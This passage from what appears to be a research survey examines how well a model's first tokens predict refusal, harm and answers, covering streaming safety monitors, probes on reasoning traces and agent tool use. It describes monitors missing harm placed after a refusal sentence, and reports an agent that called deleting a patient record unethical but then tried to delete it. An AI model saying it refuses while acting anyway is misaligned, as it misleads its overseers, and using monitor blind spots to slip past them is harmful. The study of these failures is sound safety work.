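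In the base version of Gemma 4, before instruction tuning, the opener mattered much more. The probabilities were more evenly spread, and accuracy fell from 70.0% with the first-ranked opener to 55.3% with the twentieth. This may be because a base model has learned to continue many kinds of text, so an unusual opener may lead it to write something other than a worked solution. An instruction-tuned model tries to solve the problem however the response starts. The comparison covers all of Gemma's later training at once, so it can't show which stage made the difference.

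Kim and No suggest that reinforcement learning contributes to the excess confidence. In the training they studied, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and every token in a solution gets the same credit or blame, depending on whether the solution scored above or below the average for that problem. The most common opener therefore gets credit for many correct solutions, and its probability rose steadily in their training runs.

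But a common opener also appears in many wrong solutions. If openers had no effect on correctness, the credit and blame should roughly cancel out over many problems. In most of the models, the preferred opener has a small accuracy advantage, which may be enough to explain the rise because training can keep reinforcing even a slight advantage.

The opener still influences how the model approaches a problem. Kim and No used this to improve training by choosing four openers at random from the top 20 for each problem and dividing the attempts equally among them. This raised the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy on four harder mathematics benchmarks from 37.6% to 43.8%. In a separate test on the 3B model, applying the procedure to the first token raised accuracy on school mathematics from 84.5% to 86.3%, while applying it to the second token raised accuracy to only 85.3%.

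Confident first tokens matter more when the answer is only a few words long, because a model that opens with the wrong name has little text left in which to correct it. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines factual questions where the model starts with a wrong token even though the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2. The average probability of the wrong token rises with model size in instruction-tuned models but stays near 0.3 in base models. Even in short answers, the right first token doesn't guarantee the right answer. In one case the answer was Adam Smith, and the model wrote "Adam" and then "Lambert".

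## Long responses that change course after the opening

A long response has more room than a short factual answer to depart from its opening. A model can refuse at first and then give the requested content, or begin to help and then decline. The opening predicts the rest of the response well only if such reversals are rare in ordinary use, where the model writes its own opening.

### Four combinations of opening and remainder

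Suppose a student asks a chat model for a book report to hand in as the student's own work. The model could respond in any of these ways:

| Opening and remainder | Example |
|---|---|
| Refuses and keeps refusing | "I can't write work for you to hand in as your own. Could you ask for more time?" |
| Refuses, then supplies the content | "I can't do your homework, but a report might go like this: *Charlotte's Web* is about a pig named Wilbur…" |
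| Begins to help, then declines | "I'd be glad to help with your report! I can't write it for you to hand in, though." |
| Complies throughout | "*Charlotte's Web* is about a pig named Wilbur…" |

Refusals with friendly openings seem to be rare. Howard and colleagues found only 31 among the 8,512 refusals their seven models gave under greedy decoding, or 0.36%. All but one came from Llama 3.1 8B and two small Gemma 4 models. The decline started a median of 22 tokens into the response, and in 29 of the 31 cases the model had given none of the requested content by then, so most were ordinary refusals with a polite first clause. But the team capped responses at 128 tokens, so it couldn't have seen a model stop halfway through a long answer. It also searched only responses that its AI judges had labelled refusals, so it may have missed some that gave most of the content before declining.

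The opposite case, a refusal followed by the harmful content, is rare among the unsafe responses in one safety monitor's training data. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a set of 478,532 responses, of which 73.3% comply, 19.7% refuse and 7.0% do some of both. Only 3,122 of the 144,721 unsafe responses have any safe text before the harm, so refusals followed by harmful content can make up at most 2.2% of them.

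These figures come from a constructed dataset, so they don't measure how often users see each of the four combinations. Lenin and colleagues got many of the harmful answers from models with weakened safety training, which tend to start answering immediately. A model with its safety training intact might hedge more often before giving a harmful answer. Measuring how often each combination occurs in ordinary use would require a large sample of ordinary traffic, with labels for both the opening and the rest of each response.

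Labelling rules also affect the counts. *WildGuard* (2024), which presents a widely used moderation model, labels a response a refusal if it helps with some parts of a request and declines others, but not if it refuses and then answers anyway. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) has a separate category for responses with substantial text on the request before the first refusal phrase.

Some responses fit none of the four rows. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, includes responses that give only general information, with no statement that anything was withheld. The study groups them with refusals, although a search for refusal phrases would count them as compliant.

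### Where in a response harm begins

Streaming monitors are classifiers that read a response while the model is writing it and can stop the response partway. Some developers train them with labels that mark where the harm starts in each harmful response, but most safety datasets only label the response as a whole.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes an automatic way to find where a response becomes harmful. Several language models continue each prefix of a harmful response, and a classifier judges each completed text. If at least 85% of the completions are unsafe or controversial, the prefix is a candidate. A second model then judges the prefix alone, without guessing what comes next. The method marks the start of harm at the first token where both tests flag the prefix.

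The 85% test estimates the prefix value, with harm as the outcome. The developers added the second test because a prefix can have a high value even when it is harmless. If the models that continue the prefix would answer a dangerous request anyway, nearly all completions may be unsafe before the response contains anything dangerous. A first-token signal can only forecast harm in this way, whereas the monitor has to detect harm already in the response.

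Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, used a simpler rule to build FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and responses. They had a language model label each sentence as harmful or harmless, then counted every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful sentences as a harmful word. In harmful responses to harmful prompts, 46.0% of sentences and 32.8% of words were labelled harmful.

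The harmful words in FineHarm are spread roughly evenly over the responses. This is consistent with the HaloGuard data, in which nearly all harmful responses are harmful from the start, because a response that is harmful throughout also has evenly spread harmful words. The FineHarm labels are crude, since "kitchen" would count as a harmful word in a harmful sentence about a kitchen knife.

People also find it hard to agree on the exact token where harm starts, so the Qwen team asked annotators to mark the first unsafe sentence and kept 813 responses on which they agreed. In about 86% of these, the streaming monitor's first flag fell within the marked sentence. This figure depends heavily on how readily the monitor flags text. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) reports an exact-hit rate of only 43.3% for Qwen3Guard's streaming version when false alarms are limited to 1%.

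In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses where it was easy to locate. Qwen3Guard's streaming version and the monitor trained on FineHarm both tended to flag the response before that token, which Fang and colleagues attribute to overreliance on keywords. This result is compatible with the Qwen team's, because a flag can come before the marked token and still fall within the right sentence.

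### How much a monitor has to read

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of detector on FineHarm. The first was trained on complete responses and run on each response in full. The second was the same detector, run again after every new token. The third was their streaming monitor, trained on labels for individual tokens as well as whole responses. The table gives the macro F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and averages the results for harmful and harmless responses.

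| Size of model | Reads the whole response | Same detector on partial text | Streaming monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The two smaller streaming monitors nearly match the detectors that read the full text. The 7B monitor beats its full-text counterpart, but that counterpart was probably trained badly, because it also did worse than the much smaller full-text detectors.

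On average, the streaming monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens. It caught about half of them within the first 10% and over 80% within the first 30%. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 10% is roughly 42 words and 18% is roughly 75, which is early enough to prevent most of the harm but far beyond the first token. The 18% applies only to responses that the monitor stops. To clear a response as safe, the monitor has to process the whole response, since harm could still appear in the last paragraph.

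The high scores partly reflect the test data, which came from the same dataset as the training data. The 7B monitor has an F1 score of 97.2 on harmful responses in FineHarm, but it averaged 74.5 when Fang and colleagues tested it on three other benchmarks. The Qwen team's streaming versions scored about two points below its versions that read the whole response across several public benchmarks.

Newer monitors also react quickly. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that its monitor, which checks each sentence, caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences, with false alarms on 7.4% of safe ones. *Run One, Get Two* tested three monitors on the Qwen team's 813 responses and allowed each a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its own monitor caught 83.6%, with a median delay of 5 tokens after the harm began. Qwen3Guard's streaming version caught 84.7%, with a median delay of 7 tokens. The third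 monitor, from *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), reads the hidden states of the model that is writing. It caught 71.8%, also with a median delay of 7 tokens.

The ranking changes with the test data. On a benchmark released with SingProbe, the SingProbe monitor did best. The same language model labelled both that benchmark and SingProbe's training data, which may have given the monitor an advantage.

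### When a monitor mostly reads the prompt

A monitor that receives both the prompt and the response can score well by relying mostly on the prompt. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one became harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. In the training data for their first monitor, nearly all the harmful responses were harmful from the start. This monitor flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%.

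When the monitor did flag a harmful response, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began. Lenin and colleagues also point out that the monitor never flagged only the safe response in a pair, and they take this as a sign that its flags depended on the prompt. That argument is weak, because a monitor that classified every response correctly would never flag only the safe one either. The early flags and the many pairs in which it flagged both responses are much better evidence.

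Their measurements of another version of the monitor come closest to testing the first token alone. The monitor's average first-token score was 0.59 for safe responses it later flagged by mistake and 0.24 for other safe responses, so the first score helped predict false alarms. But these averages don't give a detection rate, and it remains unclear how many harmful responses a monitor could catch from the first token alone.

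To correct the problem, the team trained a copy of the monitor on another 106,043 responses, including a safe and a harmful one for each prompt. About half of the harmful responses started with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal. Averaging the weights of the original and retrained monitors raised the F1 score across six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6.

The averaging reduced detection of harm that starts mid-response. In an earlier round, the retrained monitor alone detected 72.6% of this harm and the equal average detected 47.6%, although the average had the better benchmark score (81.0 against 76.3). Detecting a change of course adds little to the score on benchmarks where most harm starts immediately. Attackers can exploit monitors that miss these changes. One earlier monitor in the series missed harmful responses if someone put a refusal sentence in front of them.

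### Training for partial help

Refusal training teaches a model to decide whether to answer a request, so its opening tends to reveal the decision. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a different approach, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward for a response is

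reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1 and apply to the whole final response. A seriously unsafe answer gets a safety score of 0 and therefore no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal may be fully safe but gets little reward because it doesn't help. If a general answer scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, its reward is 0.6. The helpfulness score also counts useful alternatives and clear explanations, so a refusal that goes on to offer either can still get a good reward.

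One of their examples is a request for the electrical details needed to ignite fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training, answered in full. When the question was worded to sound slightly more suspicious, o3 refused in one sentence. GPT-5 opened its answer to the original question with "Sorry" and declined to give the details, but then listed safety standards to follow and offered to draft a checklist of questions for equipment suppliers. A score based on the opening would not distinguish this answer from o3's one-sentence refusal.

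Yuan and colleagues compared two models that were similar apart from their training method, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made responses safer when a request could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On clearly malicious requests, safety was about the same overall, with a small decline for requests about illegal activity. Among the safe responses to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4.

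In a separate evaluation, people compared responses to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

The differences between GPT-5 and o3 were larger, but those models differ in much more than their safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses had a moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

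These evaluations judge whole responses, so they don't measure how well the opening predicts the outcome. The opening likely predicts less after safe-completion training than after refusal training. Suppose a refusal-trained model opens half its responses with "Sorry" and half with "Here". The helpfulness score is always 1 after "Sorry" and always 4 after "Here", so the first token explains all of the variance in helpfulness. Suppose that after safe-completion training, "Sorry" leads to a 2 or a 3 with equal probability, and "Here" leads to a 3 or a 4. The average scores are 2.5 and 3.5, so the variance between openings is 0.25. The variance within each opening is also 0.25, so the first token explains only half of the total.

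The effect on safety could be different. If nearly all responses are safe whatever their opening, the opening predicts little about safety. The few unsafe responses might contain one unsafe detail in otherwise acceptable guidance, which an early signal would probably miss.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that makes a model's refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing what it refuses. With such a method, an opening "Sorry" could still reliably indicate that the model will withhold the requested content, but indicate little about how useful the rest of the response will be.

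### Drift within one response

A response can also move away from its opening gradually, for example if general safety advice becomes more specific until it amounts to instructions. There is little evidence on this kind of drift. Lenin and colleagues describe an answer about pesticide toxicity that turns, after several paragraphs, into a method for making a poison, but give no rate for such cases.

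Datasets with labels for tokens or sentences can't measure drift on their own. FineHarm shows where harmful words occur in responses already known to be harmful. Researchers would need to estimate the probability that harm begins in the next stretch of text, given that the response has been safe so far. They would also need to compare responses to the same prompts, because prompts that get long answers differ from those that get short ones.

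Without this comparison, longer responses could look as if they drift when they don't. Suppose the chance that harm begins is 0.1% in every 100 tokens, no matter how long the model has been writing. A 100-token response then has a 0.1% chance of becoming harmful and a 2,000-token response about 2%, only because the longer response has more places where harm can start.

Factual accuracy raises the same difficulty. The SingProbe monitor produces a score for likely factual errors at every token, but its training labels mostly apply to whole responses, so a rising score wouldn't by itself show that the model is becoming less accurate. In the example from Bigelow and colleagues, the likely answer switched from Robin Tunney to Mia Sara at a single token. A few such switches could lower the average accuracy of the later parts of many responses, even if no single response declined gradually.

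## The first thinking token of reasoning models

Reasoning models write a thinking trace before they answer, so thousands of tokens can separate the first token from the answer. In the trace, the model may write an objection to the request, examine it and drop it. If this often changed whether the model refuses, the first thinking token would predict refusal poorly.

### A refusal signal before the reasoning starts

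In June 2026, Ri and colleagues tested four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Their 2,500 harmful prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection of requests disguised to get past safety training, and FORTRESS, a set of expert-written prompts about national security and public safety. They also used 6,750 harmless prompts, many of which look dangerous. Each model responded once to each prompt. Four classifiers judged the final answer without seeing the reasoning trace, and an answer counted as a refusal if at least three classified it as one.

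For each model, the team trained a probe on the hidden state at the first thinking token and a second classifier on that token's text. The last two columns of the table give average rates over repeated responses and use a smaller set of 2,885 harmless prompts.

| Model | AUROC, hidden state | AUROC, token text | Complied with harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.499 | 86.9% | 6.0% |
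| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.949 | 0.500 | 70.6% | 21.2% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.897 | 0.515 | 47.3% | 38.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.939 | 0.601 | 26.5% | 44.9% |

The AUROCs in the table are for harmful and harmless prompts together. The paper's headline range is slightly lower, at 0.84 to 0.95, presumably because it comes from scoring the two groups separately. Balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%. The token's text is almost useless for prediction, so the probe must rely on what the hidden state contains about the prompt. (A later section asks whether such scores reflect anything more than the kind of prompt.)

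Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 positions in the prompt to find out where the signal arises. The signal was weak over most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end. This fits the earlier finding that refusal depends heavily on whether the model is at the start of its turn.

A small medical experiment in *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) suggests that recognising danger and refusing happen at different times. The method puts a model's internal state at each token into words. While the model was reading the request, a safety concern appeared in 11 of the 14 cases it went on to refuse, but explicit refusal appeared in only five. Once the model began to respond, refusal appeared in all 14. In six other cases the model raised the same concerns and then complied.

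Ri and colleagues also measured how well the hidden states separate eventual refusals from eventual compliances at each point in the trace. They divided the squared distance between the two groups' averages by the variance within the groups. This ratio was high at the first token, fell through the middle of the trace and rose again at the end. Five other models showed the same pattern, including Qwen3-32B, the largest in the paper. The ratio can fall in the middle without the information disappearing, because the hidden state there also reflects whatever the trace is discussing, which increases the variance within each group.

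### Cutting the trace short

A predictable outcome could still depend on the trace, if the reasoning reliably led there. To study this, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces per prompt and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each cut, the model wrote eight final answers. They then computed the continuation variance defined in the first section, 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of the eight answers that refuse, and averaged it over the traces. If every answer were a fair coin flip, the expected average would be 0.875 instead of 1, because estimating q from n samples multiplies the expected value by 1 − 1/n.

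In all four models, the continuation variance was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut and fell further at later cuts. A value of 0.19 is what we would see if every cut led to refusal either 5% or 95% of the time.

Ri and colleagues conclude that the rest of the trace rarely changes the outcome. The test doesn't quite show this, because the model had to answer immediately after each cut. Low variance at 20% means the answers written at that point agree with one another, but they could still differ from the answer the model would give after finishing the trace. A model that always complied when it had to answer after 20% of its trace, and always refused after the full trace, would have zero continuation variance at both points, even though the last 80% reversed the outcome. A stronger test would compare the refusal rate at the 20% cut with the rate at the end of the same trace.

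### Answers with and without thinking

For a more direct comparison of outcomes, the team also sampled 32 responses to each prompt with thinking switched on and 32 with it switched off, and recorded whether most responses in each set were refusals. The majority outcome was the same in both sets for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Some of the differences may be noise, because two sets of responses to a prompt with nearly even odds of refusal can have different majorities by chance.

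A change on up to 30% of prompts is substantial, but it didn't make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With thinking on, Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4 tended to comply more with both kinds of request, while GPT-OSS tended to refuse more of both. No model improved on both kinds of request. Forcing the models to think past their usual stopping point made little further difference.

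The team also tested nine published defences. Some insert safety reminders into the reasoning trace, and others retrain the model. None of the 36 combinations of model and defence reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Two methods that retrain the model on reasoning traces from other sources also weakened the early signal, lowering the first-token probe's AUROC by an average of 0.11.

### Changes of stance in the text

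Thinking traces can look as if the model is going back and forth about whether to help. Ri and colleagues examined four traces for each of 500 prompts, half of which were harmful. Three commercial language models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. In a reliability test, all three models agreed on only 64% of the sentences, so the labels are somewhat uncertain.

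Between 15% and 34% of the traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. For each switch, the team sampled 100 final answers from just before it and 100 from just after. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. About three quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome.

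Some of the other switches may have had small effects that the test missed. With 100 answers on each side, a change from 50% to 60% would usually not be significant. Switches with a significant effect moved the outcome toward the new stance 87% to 98% of the time. Qwen3 had about one such switch in every ten traces, so the text of the trace sometimes affects the outcome.

The trace can also help maintain a refusal. To make a Llama 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs comply, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, edited its hidden states. The edit reversed 39% of the model's refusals when they kept the original trace and 70% when they removed it.

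Ri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only open-weight models of moderate size, and only for refusal and compliance. Their results don't cover deception, factual accuracy, privacy or conversations with several turns. The researchers also did not identify which stage of training produces the early signal.

### Onset refusal collapse

The experiments so far only read the first thinking token, but in *First Token Matters* (September 2026), Yang and colleagues changed it. They studied distilled reasoning models, which DeepSeek made by training existing Llama and Qwen models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

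Yang and colleagues first compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. They derived a direction associated with refusal at every layer of each chat model. They then measured how strongly both models' hidden states pointed in those directions and averaged over the layers to get a score for each model. The two scores stayed fairly close while the models read a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, the reasoning model's score dropped sharply while the chat model's remained high. They call this drop "onset refusal collapse".

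Relative to the average size of the scores, the gap between the two models widened by 189% for the 8B Llama pair, 100% for the 14B Qwen pair and 20% for the 7B Qwen pair.

The directions do affect behaviour. Adding them to the Llama reasoning model's hidden states lowered its attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 45% to 21%, and subtracting them raised it to 75%. But the drop in scores at the first token may partly reflect a difference in opening words. The team identified the attention heads behind the directions by looking for those that affect whether the chat model opens with "I" or "Sure". The reasoning models open with "Okay" or "Alright", so they could score low at the first token just because they are about to write a different word.

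Two of the team's other results support this reading. The Llama reasoning model's score also dropped on harmless prompts, and its final layers favoured "Okay" and "Alright" whether the response ended in refusal or in harm. The drop therefore seems to reflect mostly how these models start to reason, and to be a poor guide to which responses will be harmful.

Opening with "Okay" doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that it made the base version of Olmo-3-7B more selective about which requests it refused, much like the versions trained to chat or reason.

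*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that many poorly aligned reasoning models keep a strong refusal signal while thinking and lose it at the last few tokens before the answer. The studies measure refusal in different ways, which could explain why they find the drop at opposite ends of the trace.

### Replacing the first token

The interventions in *First Token Matters* are better evidence that the start of the trace matters. Yang and colleagues made the reasoning models begin their traces with a short safety phrase, edited the hidden state at the first position, or inserted a token whose vector they had trained for this purpose. The table gives the share of harmful responses on StrongREJECT and the share of harmless XSTest requests that the models refused.

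| Change at the start | Harmful, Qwen 7B | Harmful, Llama 8B | Over-refusal, Qwen 7B | Over-refusal, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 37.4% | 13.2% | 5.2% |
| "Safety" | 20.1% | 4.5% | – | – |
| "Let's think about safety first." | 24.6% | 10.5% | 38.0% | 22.4% |
| Refusal direction added | 15.0% | 7.4% | – | – |
| Trained token | 4.8% | 2.2% | 37.2% | 11.6% |

The single word "Safety" worked better than the full sentence in both models. The position of the trained token also made a large difference. With a token trained for the beginning of the prompt instead, the Qwen model gave harmful responses to 64.9% of the requests and the Llama model to 41.9%. Both rates were higher than with no change, the Qwen model's by almost 16 percentage points.

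The full sentence and the trained token both increased over-refusal. The single word may do so too, but the team didn't measure this. Ri and colleagues tried the same sentence on their four models and found a similar increase. For Olmo, the sentence cut compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to 49.1%.

### How a predictable token can still matter

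Forcing the models to start with "Safety" can change the outcome even though their own first tokens barely help predict it, because they almost never start with that word otherwise.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*REACT*, 2026) ran a more revealing version of this experiment with a token unrelated to safety. They used the Llama 8B distillation, whose traces usually begin "Okay, so I'm". They edited the hidden state once, at the third token, "so", in a direction they had trained to make the response safer, then let the model continue unedited. In 94% of the StrongREJECT responses they could compare, the edit changed the next token from "I" to "the".

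They then separated the effect of the edit from the effect of the new token. A response counted as safe if Llama Guard classified both the trace and the answer as safe.

| Intervention | Change in safe responses, StrongREJECT | Change in safe responses, second request set |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the hidden state and continue | +50.7 points | +27.3 points |
| Replace only the next token | +49.6 points | +26.8 points |
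| Edit the hidden state but keep the original next token | −0.2 points | +0.7 points |

Almost the entire effect therefore passed through one token. "Safety" could work because it introduces a topic, but "the" doesn't. Perhaps the model treats the request as its own project after "Okay, so I'm" and describes what the user wants after "Okay, so the". The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

Such a token could still be useless for prediction if the model almost always chooses the same one. As a made-up example, suppose that on some prompt a model continues with "I" 97% of the time and "the" 3% of the time, and that 30% of responses are safe after "I" and 80% after "the". By the formula from the first section, the choice of token explains only about 3% of the variance in safety. If the model chose each word half the time, it would explain about 25%. In both cases, forcing "the" instead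 of "I" raises the share of safe responses by 50 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues also compared where an edit works best with where a probe predicts best. An edit with the same direction and strength at every position increased the share of safe responses by 55 points at the second token and 49 at the third, but by only 27 at the fifth and 8 to 12 from the seventh to the ninth. The probe's AUROC rose over the first five tokens, from 0.65 on the prompt alone to 0.71 at the third token and 0.75 at the fifth. A position where the outcome is easier to predict may therefore be a worse place to change it.

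The best position for the edit also depends on the opening words. When the team forced a neutral opening such as "First,", the edit worked best at the fourth token after it. This suggests that the important choice occurs within the opening phrase, but not necessarily at the first token. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* similarly reports that a brief reminder to think safely is needed only in the first few steps of reasoning.

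These large effects may be specific to distilled models. About 80% of Qwen3-8B's responses were already safe without editing. In a single run of the experiment on that model, editing the first token gave a gain of 5.9 points, and editing the fifth gave a loss of 4.8 points.

Choosing when to intervene can reduce over-refusal. Editing every response in the Llama model doubled refusals of harmless requests from 5.3% to 10.7%. Using a simple classifier on the hidden state to choose which responses to edit kept refusals at 5.4%. However, the harmless requests in this test were short, general instructions, which are much easier to tell from harmful requests than the harmless lookalikes in XSTest.

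### When all the prompts are harmful

The 0.65 for the prompt alone is much lower than the AUROCs that Ri and colleagues report. One reason is that Zhang and colleagues tested their probe only on harmful requests, so it could not score higher by distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. The two groups also used different models and trained their probes differently.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, also used only harmful prompts. They studied distilled DeepSeek models and the s1.1 family, which learned to reason from 1,000 science and mathematics examples. They trained a probe on the hidden states at the ends of sentences in each reasoning trace to predict whether the final answer would be safe. They measured the probe's F1 score for safe answers, given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

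In the 7B s1.1 model, the F1 score rose steadily from about 50 at the start of the trace to between 75 and 80 at the end. Random guesses at the base rate would have scored about 27, so the signal was useful from the start, but much of the information came later, which conflicts with the idea that reasoning is a formality. Chan and colleagues found that the score rose over the trace across model families and sizes, in tests that included models of up to 32B.

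The difference may come from training. The s1.1 models received no further safety training after learning to reason, which may have left their responses to harmful requests less settled at the start. The tests also differ, because Chan and colleagues measure how well a probe can predict the final outcome, and the probe's accuracy can improve during the trace even if the outcome was fixed earlier.

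In both studies, the text of a trace predicted the answer poorly. With 500-token traces from the same 7B model, the probe scored 69 on StrongREJECT, while GPT-4.1-nano and classifiers that read the text scored 52 or less. In one example, the model wrote in its trace that the request was illegal and that it should not respond, but then gave harmful instructions.

### Early answers to easy and hard questions

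Researchers have found similar early signals for the answers to factual and reasoning questions, but how well these signals predict the answers depends heavily on task difficulty. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small chat models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They ended each prompt with "Let's think step by step:" and used a probe to try to predict the final answer from the hidden state at the colon.

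The AUROC was at least 0.988 in every model for questions about anachronisms and social norms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Written reasoning also helped most overall on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. This is what we'd expect if the models could answer the easier questions at once but had to work out the harder ones in writing.

Even when a probe can predict a model's answer early, changing the reasoning can easily change the answer. On the anachronism questions, where the probes were nearly perfect, Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. Every model then changed more than half of its answers. The probes had predicted what the models would answer after their own reasoning, which usually agreed with the early signal.

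The team also changed many answers by adding the probe's direction to the hidden states. They added it at every generated token, including the answer itself, so this experiment doesn't show that the hidden state before the reasoning controlled the answer. In the one reasoning model they tried, a probe predicted the answer to some extent, but adding its direction rarely changed the answer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671B) and GPT-OSS (120B). They compared three ways of predicting the model's final answer: training a probe on the hidden states, forcing the model to answer early, and having another language model read the trace. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before the answer was apparent from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists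 of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

Unlike a first-token probe, these probes combine the hidden states of all the tokens so far. Ordinary probes on a single token performed near chance across the trace. The results are therefore good evidence that the answer is often available early, but they don't show that any one token contains it.

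Larger models tended to have the answer available earlier. On MMLU, the probe was accurate almost immediately for the 671B model, while for a 1.5B distillation it started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace. This may be because small models have to work out answers that large models can recall. It is unclear whether the early signal for refusal also strengthens with size.

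Some reasoning did change the answer. In one example from Boppana and colleagues, the probe initially predicted the Python 2 answer to a question about Python. Its prediction changed at step 38, when a statement that the question was about Python 3 appeared in the trace. In DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU, reconsiderations and similar turns were about twice as common per step when the probe was not highly confident throughout as when it was.

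Even on harder tests, much of the trace may come after the answer has settled. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that, on average, 32% to 67% of reasoning tokens come after the last change in the model's predicted answer. But the last change can be identified only once the trace is complete, so a monitor couldn't use it to detect a settled answer while the model is still writing.

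Refusal may resemble the easier questions, since recognising a dangerous request often depends more on knowledge than on step-by-step reasoning. Ri and colleagues' prompts were difficult because they were disguised or misleading, and models may not need long reasoning to classify them, correctly or not. Thinking might matter more for a request whose danger becomes clear only after several steps of inference.

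Hidden states can also help predict whether the reasoning will succeed. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues made this prediction before the model had written any tokens, and did so more accurately than a classifier that read the generated text. Esakkiraja, Rajeswar and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could predict whether a model would call a software tool, sometimes before the first reasoning token. Editing the hidden states along the probe's direction also changed that choice in many cases.

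## Agents that refuse in words and then act

After a chatbot refuses a request, nothing else happens until the user writes again, but an agent gets further turns. A program gives the model a task and a set of tools, such as a file reader or an email sender. It runs each tool call the model writes, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model indicates that it has finished or reaches a turn limit. Each call has its own first token, so a signal from the first call directly describes only the first message.

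An early refusal doesn't prevent an agent from making tool calls later. Unless the developer has programmed the loop to stop after a refusal, the refusal is part of the text that the model reads on its next turn. By then the model may also have read files, web pages and tool results that it had not seen when it wrote its first message.

Small risks also add up over many calls, as they do over a long response. But a refusal already in the text probably makes another one more likely. Experiments would need to measure how much more likely.

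### A refusal to delete a patient record

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, gave seven models tools for reading files, writing files and running Python code, with up to ten turns per task. Two of the four tasks asked for a wrongful change and gave a sympathetic reason, such as inflating a company's profit to save jobs. One was harmless, and one asked the agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun".

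In one run of the deletion task, the agent first said that the action would be unethical and illegal. It then read the patient database several times, and in the last recorded turn it tried to run code to delete the record. Yu and colleagues describe similar runs with Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o.

To compare models, they gave each run two scores. The text score is 1 if the agent's plan and final answer express a refusal, and the action score is 1 if the agent calls no tools. The gap is the text score minus the action score, so +1 means that the agent refused in words but used a tool. The results for the deletion task were:

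| Model | Refused in text | Avoided tools | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Llama 3 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | No | +1 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | +1 |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | No | +1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Yes | No | +1 |
| Mistral 7B | No | Yes | −1 |

Four of the six models that refused also used a tool. Mistral 7B neither refused nor used a tool, possibly because it failed to write a valid tool call.

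This is weak evidence for a general pattern. Each row is a single run on a single task, and all the models are old. Any tool call counts as a violation, so an agent that only looked at the file gets the same score as one that tried to delete the record. The score also ignores order, so an agent that used a tool first and refused at the end would get +1 too, even though Yu and colleagues' name for the pattern, "safety drift", suggests that the refusal comes first. They acknowledge that the gap doesn't measure timing and that the study is a pilot. The individual run is stronger evidence than the table because it shows the refusal coming first.

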